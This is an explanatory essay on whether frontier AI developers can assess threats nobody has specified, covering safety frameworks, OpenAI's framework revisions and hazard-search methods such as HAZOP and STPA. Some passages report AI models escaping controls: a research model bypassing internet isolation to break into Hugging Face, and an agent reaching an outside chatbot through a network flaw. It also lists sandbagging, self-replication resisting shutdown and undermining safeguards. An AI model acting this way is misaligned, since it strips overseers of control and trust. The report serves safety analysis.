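# Whether threats no one has specified can be meaningfully assessed for frontier AI

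## How frontier AI is assessed, and what an unspecified threat is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, discuss virology and carry out long tasks on a computer, and such broad abilities could also help someone do severe harm. Developers therefore test new models for dangerous abilities, usually before release. They describe how a harm could occur, then check whether the model could help cause it. This method works only for harms that somebody has described. People disagree about whether other harms can be meaningfully assessed, and the answer depends a good deal on what "unspecified" and "assess" mean.

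A developer sets out its procedure in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does about the results. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the research organisation METR compared twelve of these policies and found that most define levels of ability that would pose severe risk. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of frontier AI, has published a framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which is fairly typical, Meta names three areas of catastrophic risk (chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control), works out which catastrophes could happen in each and by what route, and requires safeguards before going ahead with any model that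 would contribute substantially to one of those routes.

### From threat model to safeguard

A frontier AI assessment usually has four linked parts: a threat model, a capability threshold, a capability evaluation and a safeguard. A common example of the threat is a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon.

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, with what abilities, and how bad the result is. For example, a person with some scientific training but no weapons experience wants to make and use an existing biological agent. An AI model supplies the missing know-how over weeks or months, and a great many people die. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, developers usually pick a broad area of risk first and then work out detailed scenarios with specialists, who draw on historical cases and their own view of what models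 will soon be able to do. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends an earlier step, in which the people designing a test settle which decision the result will inform, since that choice rules many scenarios in or out.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic sets the threshold for known weapons at a model that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Its example of a basic background is an undergraduate science degree. According to Gekker and colleagues, a good threshold meets three conditions: testers can measure it without great difficulty, a model that reaches it makes the threat more likely, and experts looking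 at the results can agree on whether the model has reached it. They would rather debate where the threshold lies while designing the test than after the scores are in. Anthropic's threshold does poorly on the third condition. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it treats its strongest models as if they had.

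A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do in a given area. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common ways of using such tests:

- The developer compares the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, the matter can rest there.
- The developer tests for a particular skill that specialists regard as the main obstacle for a novice, such as hands-on laboratory work.
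- Novices attempt a simulation of a core part of the whole process, some with the model and some without, and the developer compares their success.

Comparing a model with an older one requires the least detail about the threat. But someone must already have judged the older model safe with some list of harms in mind.

Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 using specialist panels and automated tests with pass marks. On two long virology tasks with a pass mark of 0.80, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts average 0.221. In a test of evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders, the model met all the criteria for only one pathogen out of ten, and even the lower of the two levels of concern required all ten. Anthropic doubts that this test is very informative about real biology and plans to drop it. The biology specialists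 rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4 and gave a median of 2, defined as saving an expert meaningful time. The company weighed this mixed evidence and judged that the model may have crossed the threshold for known weapons, rather than relying on a single cutoff score.

The last link is the safeguard. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. It also vets the users it exempts from the classifiers, pays outsiders to find ways around them, and guards the model's files against theft. The threat model shapes these choices. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it expects a non-expert to need dozens of exchanges over weeks or months, so it worries most about tricks that defeat the classifiers reliably and on many questions. If a single long session were enough, the company wrote, it would have less confidence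 in its protection.

With the safeguards in place, Anthropic put the remaining risk from known weapons at "low, but still not negligible". The same arrangement holds for the newest models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is available to everyone, with biology safeguards on, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions. Novel weapons have a separate, higher threshold, which the 5.2 models did not reach either, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

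Each step in the chain depends on the one before it. Without a threat model, there is no principled place to set a threshold, no particular skill to test, and no obvious content for a classifier to block. Gekker and colleagues, who favour the chain, acknowledge that it is usually impossible to define every threat model in advance. They advise starting with the main ones and revising the list as the tests develop.

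### Three kinds of unspecified threat

An unspecified threat is a way of causing severe harm for which the assessors have no threat model. This definition covers three different situations.

In the mildest kind of unspecified threat, the class of harm has a name but the particular member is unknown, as with a pathogen that no one has yet discovered or designed. Assessors can still follow much of the assessment chain because they know what an epidemic looks like, which skills a weapon-maker would need and which specialists to consult.

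The problem is worse when nobody has named the class of threat. The chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 were concerned about poisoning and fire, and the new chemicals did well on both. Nobody had considered damage to the ozone layer, and more careful work on toxicity would not have revealed it. An AI harm of this sort would have no threshold, test or panel of experts, because there would be no field that studied it.

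Outside assessments of developers already make this distinction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes a score for finding unknown risks, and separates new areas of risk from new risks within areas already listed. Its example of the second kind is a model that can suddenly take in much more text at once, and so learns unfamiliar tasks from that text. The area of risk is the same, but the ways the model could cause harm within it may have changed. One framework scored zero on this item because its developer described no procedure, internal or external, for finding either kind of risk before release.

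The remaining situation is a threat that somebody knows about but the assessors do not. An intelligence agency may hold a file on it, a laboratory scientist may have noticed it and kept quiet, or an attacker may be planning it. It is missing from the assessment because nobody has told the assessors, sometimes for good reason. Anthropic, for instance, plans to identify the most worrying routes to novel weapons and share them with policymakers, but testers at another company might never see that list. Fixing this requires access and trust between institutions, which better testing will not provide.

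The assessor decides where these boundaries fall. An assessor who defines a named class widely enough, say as "harm by disease" or "mass death", can count almost any surprise as a new member of it, but a class that wide gives a tester very little to go on.

Writers on AI often call all such threats "unknown unknowns", meaning things that people do not realise they do not know. The phrase fits a class of threat nobody has named much better than it fits an undiscovered pathogen, because assessors can at least identify the pathogen as a gap in their knowledge. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) uses the phrase for AI harms that are unknown and perhaps inconceivable, and whose probability nobody can quantify.

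### Four meanings of "assess"

Assessing a threat can mean any of four tasks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the vocabulary of the international standards on risk, which helps to distinguish the tasks.

One is finding the threat, which the standards call risk identification and define as finding, recognising and describing risks. Records of past accidents help, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that databases of AI incidents mostly rest on voluntary reports, so they cover events that drew attention better than events that were likely or severe. Ziosi and colleagues also list events with no historical precedent as an unsolved problem.

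Another part of assessment is estimating how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, which the standards call risk analysis. This requires a set of possible outcomes to assign probabilities to. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that many potential harms from frontier AI have neither happened nor been meaningfully imagined, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the outcomes.

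Testing whether a model enables the harm is another separate task, and developers put most of their effort into it. These capability evaluations measure what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the results cannot express risk by themselves, because risk also depends on who has access to the model, what they want, and what obstacles they face.

Finally, "assess" can mean showing that the total risk is acceptable. The standards use "risk evaluation" for comparing a risk with a fixed limit. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of British nuclear regulators, who treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. A limit on total risk includes risks from causes missing from the analysis, so anyone who claims to meet it is also making a claim about those causes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published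 in August, is unusually explicit about this. Its argument about misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developer did not intend, consists of eight claims, one of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Without a claim like this, low estimates for every listed threat would not justify a low estimate of the total risk.

The novice with the known weapon shows how a threat can be assessable in one of these senses and not in another. Here the threat is found and described in detail. Whether a model helps is also testable, up to a point, and the February 2026 report from Anthropic gives the result of a controlled trial. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on a detailed marking scheme. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, give or take 13 points. That is 2.53 times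 as much, somewhat short of the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as its mark, and every participant made critical errors. (The company applied its stricter safeguards anyway, because it no longer felt able to rule out the need for them.)

The trial cannot establish how likely an attack is or how much likelier the model makes it. Anthropic wrote in the same report that it still had significant uncertainty about the level of risk. It does not know how skilled the attackers would be. Experts disagree about how much depends on practical skill that no text can convey. The tests also use harmless stand-ins for the real tasks, which nobody can responsibly run. The company rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible" in February and "low" by September, but these ratings are informed judgments without the kind of frequencies used in nuclear risk assessment.

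So a full description of a threat does not guarantee an estimate of its likelihood. Conversely, it may be possible to estimate, search for or test a danger without a full description of it.

### The four positions

The first view is that a test needs a described harm, so nobody can test a model for a risk that has no threat model. OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track lean this way. The second view, which comes from safety engineering, is that a structured search of a system can find hazards that nobody had named when the search began. The third is that analysts can estimate the unidentified risk as a whole without identifying any single item in it. The fourth is that neither searching nor estimating will fully account for unidentified threats, and that people who make decisions about AI models have to allow for this.

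## The case that a risk without a threat model cannot be tested

People who hold that a test needs a described harm do not have to believe that developers have thought of everything. They can accept that undescribed dangers exist and still deny that anyone can test a model for them. At its strongest, their argument runs like this:

1. A test needs a task for the model, a pass mark, and a reading of the result, meaning an account of what the testers should conclude from it.
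2. Testers get the task, the pass mark and the reading from a threat model.
3. Without a threat model, a clean result rules nothing out, because nobody can say which harms the task has any bearing on.
4. Without a threat model, an alarming result points to no safeguard, because nobody can say what the safeguard would have to prevent.
5. A procedure that can neither rule out a danger nor guide the response to it is not a test for that danger.

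It follows that nobody can test a model for a risk that has no threat model.

The case depends mainly on the claim that every choice in designing a test comes from a threat model and has no right answer without one. The biology tests in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) support this. They are designed around much the same attacker as Anthropic's, a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon. Specialists therefore wrote tests for five stages of the process, from the first idea to the weapon's release. The threshold is help that goes meaningfully beyond what the novice could get from the tools of 2021. How hard testers should push the model also depends on the attacker. If OpenAI planned to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, attackers could retrain it, so the testers should retrain it too.

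Tests of chlorofluorocarbons for poisoning and fire risks correctly came back clean, but those results had no bearing on whether the chemicals would damage the ozone layer. An alarming result could be just as hard to use. Suppose a new model is far better than its predecessors at predicting how large crowds will move. Testers may find that unsettling, but until somebody works out who could use it to do harm, and how, they cannot tell whether to block such requests, vet the people who make them, or leave the model alone.

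Other writers on AI risk also start from a specified threat. In a 2024 paper on AI models that anyone can download, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues made identifying the threat the first step of their framework for judging risk. Holden Karnofsky wants each tripwire (an ability that should trigger new precautions once a model has it) to be based on a plausible threat model.

Developers also have practical reasons for this policy, since testing effort is limited and they release models often. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the company's faster pace of releases as a reason to rely more on automated tests, with expert studies to check them. A virologist who spends a week on an open-ended search has a week less to test for risks involving viruses.

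The other practical worry is that no test result could refute the claim that a model may be dangerous in a way nobody has thought of. Anyone can make that claim about any model, so if it were enough to stop a release, it would stop every release, including that of a safer replacement for a dangerous model. This is a good reason not to let the claim alone block a release. It is a weaker reason to spend nothing on looking for undescribed dangers, because a developer can set the search budget in advance, and the search may find something specific enough to test.

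### How OpenAI changed course

OpenAI has taken both positions on this question. In December 2023, it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), which had four tracked categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company described the list as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and made seeking out "unknown unknowns" one of the framework's five main elements.

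OpenAI's Preparedness team was to watch for new categories of catastrophic risk and argue for adding them, drawing on new research and on misuse the company saw among its users. It would take its case to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, and the case would then go to the company's leadership. The team was also to send a monthly report to the panel, the leadership and the board.

However, the workstream did not test unknown risks. OpenAI rated each of the four tracked categories on a scale from "low" to "critical" and barred the release of any model that still scored above "medium" after safeguards. Unknown unknowns had no scale, so they could not receive a score that would block a release. The team's task was to notice a new threat and describe it, after which testing could begin as usual. Someone who accepts the five premises could accept this process too.

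OpenAI dropped the workstream in version 2, published in April 2025. It also replaced the warning about an incomplete list with a statement that it believes "a limited number" of AI capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The two statements are compatible, since a limited number can still be larger than the number on the list, but the emphasis is very different. An appendix lists twelve key changes, down to the lower priority of safety drills, but omits this one.

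Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- The risk is plausible, meaning that somebody can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
- It is measurable. OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- It is severe, in that a plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale just defined.
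- It is net new. Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right.

Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met all five.

A threat that nobody has described fails the criteria of plausibility, measurability and severity, because they require a pathway, a test and a threat model respectively. It could still be net new and irremediable without anyone knowing. The criteria also exclude some threats that people have described at length. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not meet them, and now deals with it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The AI commentator Mowshowitz disputed that such harm is easy to reverse. He argued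 that once a model had begun persuading people, the persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo, because they and others would be persuaded not to try.

For risks that fall short, OpenAI created a half-way group called Research Categories. There are five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction
- sandbagging, or performing differently in safety tests than in real use
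- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological capabilities

OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better measurements for these, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. It has set no High or Critical thresholds for them but has sketched some responses. For example, if a model appears to be sandbagging, OpenAI might change how it draws out the model's abilities or assume a conservative upper bound on those abilities.

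Research Categories make the policy much less strict by letting a risk get attention and money before anyone knows how to measure it. But someone has to name the risk first, and version 2 doesn't assign anyone the specific task of looking for missing categories. OpenAI says only that it will review the tracked categories periodically, or when it learns something significant, and the whole framework at least once a year.

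### Two reactions to the removal

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, welcomed the change. In a footnote to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he wrote that the unknown-unknowns category "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it". He did not elaborate, but the rest of the post shows that he did not want lighter oversight. He found the standard for safeguards too vague to commit OpenAI to much, and he was worried by the plans for dealing with misaligned models. He also wrote that OpenAI had ignored the 2023 framework's promise of independent audits. The 2025 version provides for outside evaluation only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, which he called weaker but more honest.

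Mowshowitz drew the opposite conclusion. He thought the category's purpose was to cover threats nobody had yet identified. OpenAI now revises the framework once a risk becomes known, which he regards as completely different. He connected the category's removal to a broader complaint that OpenAI assumes it can list the risks one by one and match a safeguard to each. He thought this could work for models that do only what people can anticipate, but not for models more capable than the people assessing them.

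Neither reaction fully fits the 2023 text. Stein-Perlman is right that it made little sense to list unknown unknowns beside four categories that had scales and consequences, because no result could have changed a score for unknown unknowns. But the workstream made sense as a search for missing categories. Mowshowitz treats it as a threat category in its own right, which is more than OpenAI had promised. A model would have faced no extra restriction while the search found nothing. In 2025 OpenAI gave up a named team with a standing duty to carry out that search. If the company had been ignoring the duty, the practical loss was small, though outsiders lost a commitment they could hold it to.

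### The rewrite announced in 2026

OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026, after two events. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, one of its research models got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). Then, on 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities, the higher of its two thresholds.

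Little of OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is about the rewrite of its framework. The company said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework and covers both training and deployment. It described new monitoring, stronger isolation of its research computers and more work on alignment, but did not mention searching for unnamed categories of risk. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came closest in two remarks, though neither commits the company to any procedure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, quotes him as saying that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". He also told reporters to expect new models to do unprecedented things in the real world, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

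OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the 2025 thresholds and concluded that Astra met the critical one. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that the company was working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the company's layers of protection, which are alignment, isolation, blocking and monitoring.

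OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, mainly to meet Californian and European law. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks, a wording that has its own legal consequences. In it, OpenAI explains that its evaluations test the specific threats it has found through threat modelling. Its policy on this point has not changed since 2025.

OpenAI had already described the threat involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so the incident doesn't prove that a list of threats will always miss something. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that a model able to bypass isolation or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track all its other risks. Constantin reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI misjudged one model's ability, and someone who accepts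 the five premises can fairly answer that the remedy is to better measure a danger already on the list.

### How far the argument reaches

The argument is strongest for targeted tests, because nobody can design the equivalent of Anthropic's trial on biological weapons for a harm that nobody has described. But two of its supporting premises are too strong, and the lack of a targeted test does not rule out other kinds of assessment.

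Even without a threat model, a clean result on an ordinary test of ability can rule out some harms if the model is weak. A model that cannot complete ten steps without human help cannot carry out any ten-step harm by itself, whether or not anyone has described that harm. OpenAI accepts "lack of autonomous capability" as one possible ground for judging that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. Such reassurance becomes rarer as models improve, and it provides little evidence about harm by people who use a model as an assistant.

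Even with a threat model, clean results are also less conclusive than the premise implies. OpenAI treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get from it. Stein-Perlman objected that the whole purpose of such testing is to find an upper bound, and recommended adding a safety buffer to the results. A targeted test narrows down a particular worry, which an untargeted one may not, but a low score on either doesn't rule out the risk.

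Even without a threat model, an alarming result can point to general safeguards: stopping a model, isolating it, or not releasing it. OpenAI's new monitoring relies on these. According to OpenAI, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

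In September 2026, an agent working on a search task during training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the network's address system, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports. The monitors caught it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took about two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause. Staff did not need to know what harm the agent might eventually have done to make these decisions.

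One possible reply is that "unauthorised access" is itself a described harm. If so, a tester needs a much thinner description than a threat model, with no attacker, no sequence of steps towards a catastrophe and no estimate of the damage. A better reply is that general safeguards are imprecise and take a lot of resources. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and reports that its tighter security has brought great cost and delay to its research. A developer can respond to an alarming result without a threat model, but this takes far more resources than blocking only the kind of request that a threat model identifies.

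To conclude that a threat can't be assessed because it has no targeted test, one must also assume that testing is the only way to assess a threat. The argument itself gives a reason to doubt this assumption, because if a threat model has to come before the test, somebody must produce it by other means. OpenAI does so with what it calls a holistic risk assessment, which draws on its own research, outside specialists, industry bodies and the US government. That work is an assessment, and it begins before the threats have threat models. The five premises also leave open whether anyone can estimate how much risk remains outside the list.

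AI self-improvement, one of the categories OpenAI tracks, is a partial exception to this argument. One danger OpenAI sees is that self-improvement could speed up research so much that new risks appear faster than staff can identify them, so part of the harm is unspecified. OpenAI tracks the category anyway because it can measure the pace of research, which would increase before those harms appeared. One sign that a model has crossed the critical threshold would be a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This suggests that a developer can sometimes test for the conditions in which undescribed harms would multiply, even though it cannot test for the harms themselves.

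### Whether "measurable" describes the risk or the tools

Version 2 relies heavily on the criterion of measurability, and it counts a risk as measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt a suitable test. Whether a risk is measurable therefore depends partly on the risk itself and partly on who is measuring it and what tools and access they have.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the Research Categories partly because nobody can fully study the development of such weapons without classified information. A government laboratory with the right clearances could presumably test the same model more thoroughly. OpenAI also thinks nuclear risks are likely to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, so the move does not imply that OpenAI considers the danger minor. Similarly, OpenAI wrote that its threat models for autonomous replication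 were not yet mature enough, and that it might promote the category later.

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category in 2023 and removed it from its framework in April 2025. It returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation", one of four risk categories in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Neither change followed from a new way of measuring the risk. When the category returned, OpenAI still had no settled way of assessing it, and thought that monitoring after release would often work better than testing before release.

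Some risks may never be measurable, perhaps because the only informative test would be too dangerous to run, or because the harm depends on how millions of people react to a model over several years. But most of the risks OpenAI has set aside seem hard to measure because of limits in current methods or access. So although measurability is a sensible way to decide where testing would be useful, it is a poor guide to how dangerous a risk is. Mowshowitz made much the same point about the Research Categories, arguing that a risk does not go away just because quantifying it needs more research. He wanted OpenAI to define thresholds for these categories anyway and rely on qualitative judgment until better tests were available.

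According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, when tests on a tracked risk were inconclusive, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It can do so because the threshold exists and has safeguards attached. A risk with no category has no threshold to presume crossed, and OpenAI has published no rule for what its staff should do instead.

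## The case that hazards can be found without naming them first

If a test needs a threat model, somebody has to find the threat before anyone can test for it. Engineers in the chemical industry and aviation have done this for decades through hazard identification, a structured search for ways a system could cause harm, which they carry out before estimating how likely any of those harms are. They argue that a team can find hazards it had never thought of by working through a description of the system in a fixed order. The team has to name some things at the start, such as the parts of a plant or the losses it wants to avoid, but it doesn't need a list of hazards.

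### HAZOP

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company that was having trouble with the much larger plants it was building in the 1960s. One plant took about three years to reach full capacity, and ICI abandoned another within six months of startup, as Crawley recalls in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (2018). In the early 1960s, three people met three days a week for four months to study the design of a new phenol plant, according to the Society of Chemical Industry's *Safety first* (2016). They looked for ways the process could depart from the plan and asked what would follow. ICI tried out the full method on a boiler plant in 1968. Its first course for outsiders, held in 1974 shortly after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people, was fully booked.

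The modern procedure, as Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues describe it in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* (2022), goes roughly like this:

1. The team divides the process into parts small enough to discuss, such as one pipe, one vessel or one step of a procedure.
2. For each part, it writes down the design intent, meaning what the designers want that part to do.
3. It lists the parameters that matter there, such as flow, temperature and pressure.
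4. It combines each parameter with a set of guidewords: "no", "more", "less", "part of", "as well as", "reverse", "other than", "early", "late", "before" and "after". Each combination suggests a deviation from the design intent.
5. For each deviation that makes sense, it looks for causes and consequences, at first ignoring the protective equipment already in the design.
6. It records the existing safeguards and any action that somebody should take.

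For a pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor, "no" and "flow" together give "no cooling water", and the team asks how that could happen and what it would lead to. The answer may be a runaway reaction, too much pressure in the vessel and a release of chemicals, which the team can reach without anyone having to think of a runaway reaction before the meeting. With "reverse" and "flow", the team asks whether the reactor's contents could travel back up the pipe. With "as well as", they ask what else might be in the water.

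A plant with 40 parts, six parameters for each and all 11 guidewords gives 2,640 combinations. Many are meaningless, but Crawley complains that teams used to go through every one, with a chairperson reciting the pairs of parameters and guidewords and the team giving them little thought. He recommends choosing the realistic pairs in advance, which requires a good understanding of the process.

The guidewords don't contain any hazards, so a HAZOP depends heavily on its team. A facilitator leads the team, which includes designers, users and safety specialists. In Crawley's view, facilitators should not supply an answer even when they have seen the same problem before, because that discourages the team. If someone raises an eyebrow or says a hesitant "err", the facilitator should notice and draw that person into the discussion. Facilitators should also stop when the team gets tired, which can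 happen within five minutes.

Crawley's best example is a 1984 study of drilling on the Clyde oil platform. The design included a two-way diverter, a device that vents shallow pockets of high-pressure gas. Using the guideword "as well as", the team saw that the device was unreliable and that its bends could wear away. The platform used a single diverter instead, which Crawley says was a world first. The team also found that a surge of gas could blow out a seal in another piece of equipment, so the designers made the seal deeper. Crawley believes these two changes could have reduced the damage on Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. That is one engineer's judgment in hindsight, but the Clyde team did find both faults before an accident, using a guideword that is not specific to gas or erosion.

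Mocellin and colleagues warn that HAZOP's formal structure gives people a false sense that the analysis is complete. A team can fill in every row of the worksheet and still miss a cause that none of its members knows about.

### STPA

HAZOP looks for departures from what the designers wanted, but accidents can also happen when every component works as designed. According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed a new model of accidents in the early 2000s, which she and a colleague, Thomas, later developed into STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis). STPA treats safety as a control problem and looks for ways people, software and equipment could together fail to keep a system under control.

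Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, explain the steps with an aircraft as the example:

- **Losses** are the outcomes to avoid, such as deaths, injuries and damage to the aircraft.
- **Hazards** are states of the whole system that could lead to a loss. An aircraft that leaves the runway is in such a state. Turning each hazard around gives a constraint: the aircraft must stay on the runway.
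- **The control structure** is a diagram of who or what controls what, and how information comes back. In the braking system, the crew and the automatic brake both act on the hydraulics and the wheels, and sensors report the wheels' speed.
- **Unsafe control actions** are commands that could lead to a hazard. The analyst asks of each command what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it in the wrong situation, gave it at the wrong time, or kept it up for too long or too short a time. One result is that the crew does not brake by hand when the automatic brake is doing too little.
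- **Loss scenarios** explain why an unsafe control action might occur. When the anti-skid system is working, the signal for wheel speed may briefly drop to zero. Two controllers that rely on the signal then have the same wrong picture of what the wheels are doing.

A search for broken parts could easily miss the last of these causes, because the anti-skid system is working correctly and the problem is how other controllers interpret the signal.

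STPA's inventors claim that it finds more causes of accidents than other techniques. Koessler and Schuett report that this is still disputed, and that STPA may find different causes rather than more of them, which would be a reason to use it alongside an older method. STPA also takes a long time to learn and apply, and has no standard procedure.

### Working backward from a loss

Some simpler methods, like STPA, start from a bad outcome and work back to how it could come about. In the fishbone method, a team writes an undesired event at the head of a diagram shaped like a fish skeleton. The team draws a bone for each broad category of cause, such as equipment, people or procedures, and keeps asking "why?" along each bone until the answers are no longer useful. In Koessler and Schuett's example, the event is the failure of an aircraft tyre. One possible cause is a mismatched pair of tyres,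 which could have come about because somebody replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

Fault trees, common in the nuclear industry, work backward in a similar way and also record whether an event needs several causes together or only one. In both methods, the team starts by naming the loss and then searches for what could lead to it.

Crawley describes an accident investigation that shows how much it helps to have a known loss. A water tank on an offshore platform had collapsed, and the investigators repeatedly tested and rejected the theory that overfilling and siphoning had caused it. They then went through the drawings with guidewords, until one of these led a team member to realise that the slope of a vent pipe could trap a little water. The water would seal the vent, a vacuum would form and the tank would collapse. Crawley thinks that an ordinary HAZOP before the accident would probably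 not have found this.

Backward methods also have limits. A fishbone diagram shows separate chains of causes, so it shows feedback loops and competition between companies poorly. If the team leaves out a category, it misses every cause in that category. Koessler and Schuett note that asking "why?" does not always produce a new idea about a problem people have already thought about for a long time.

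### A worked example: public access to a model that designs molecules

Suppose a company offers the public a model that designs molecules. The design intent is that registered users ask for molecules suited to a purpose they gave at sign-up. The service answers most requests at once but holds flagged ones until a trained reviewer approves them. Staff suspend users who break the rules. A short HAZOP of this service might include the following rows.

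| Guideword | Parameter | Deviation | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Review | Nobody looks at a flagged request | Does the service keep holding the answer, or release it after a set time? |
| More | Requests | One user sends far more requests than the designers expected | Does any reviewer see these requests together, or only one at a time? |
| As well as | User | Other people use the account alongside the registered user | Would the company know if a customer shared or resold its access? |
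| Other than | Purpose | A user asks for work unrelated to the purpose given at sign-up | Does anyone compare requests with the sign-up form? |
| Reverse | Information | Flags should inform the company about users, but refusals inform users about the company's concerns | How much does a refusal disclose? |
| Late | Suspension | Staff suspend an account after the user has already taken the results | What can the company still do, and whom should it tell? |

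An experienced security team would probably have thought of most of these without the table. "As well as" and "reverse" are more useful because they lead to problems that a team can easily miss when everyone is thinking about a single malicious user.

The team would then work through each row. For "as well as", one cause could be a customer that builds its own product on the service and passes on requests from hundreds of people. The company has vetted the customer but not those people, so a reviewer may judge a request by the wrong person's stated purpose. The existing safeguard might be a ban on resale in the terms of use, which would not detect resale. A sensible action would be to require such customers to identify their own users and to make one member of staff responsible for checking that they do.

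STPA would treat the reviewer as a controller and approval as a control action. An unsafe control action would be approving a request the reviewer should have held. In one loss scenario, the user changed jobs after signing up, so the form gives the wrong employer and purpose. The reviewer follows the procedure and the software works, but, as with the aircraft's brakes, the controller's picture of the situation is wrong.

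All these findings concern how people reach the model and how staff oversee it. The table is much less useful for finding an unknown danger in the molecules. The chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons could have used such a service without causing any of the deviations in the table, because they were honest users with a legitimate purpose and their product worked as intended.

### Attempts to carry the methods over to AI

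Koessler and Schuett made an early attempt to bring these techniques to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does at least as well as people on a wide range of cognitive tasks. They found more than 100 techniques in other industries and selected ten. They recommended the fishbone method and encouraged companies to use STPA, but advised them to begin with something simpler. They also said these techniques would not be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI, and that companies should test their models for dangerous abilities as well.

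They left out HAZOP partly because they considered it a hardware reliability technique that might be too simple for risks with many interacting causes. They also preferred the freedom of the fishbone method, which has no fixed guidewords. This second reason is debatable. Fixed guidewords can produce nonsense, but they also make a team consider combinations it would not have thought of, which is necessary when searching for threats no one has described.

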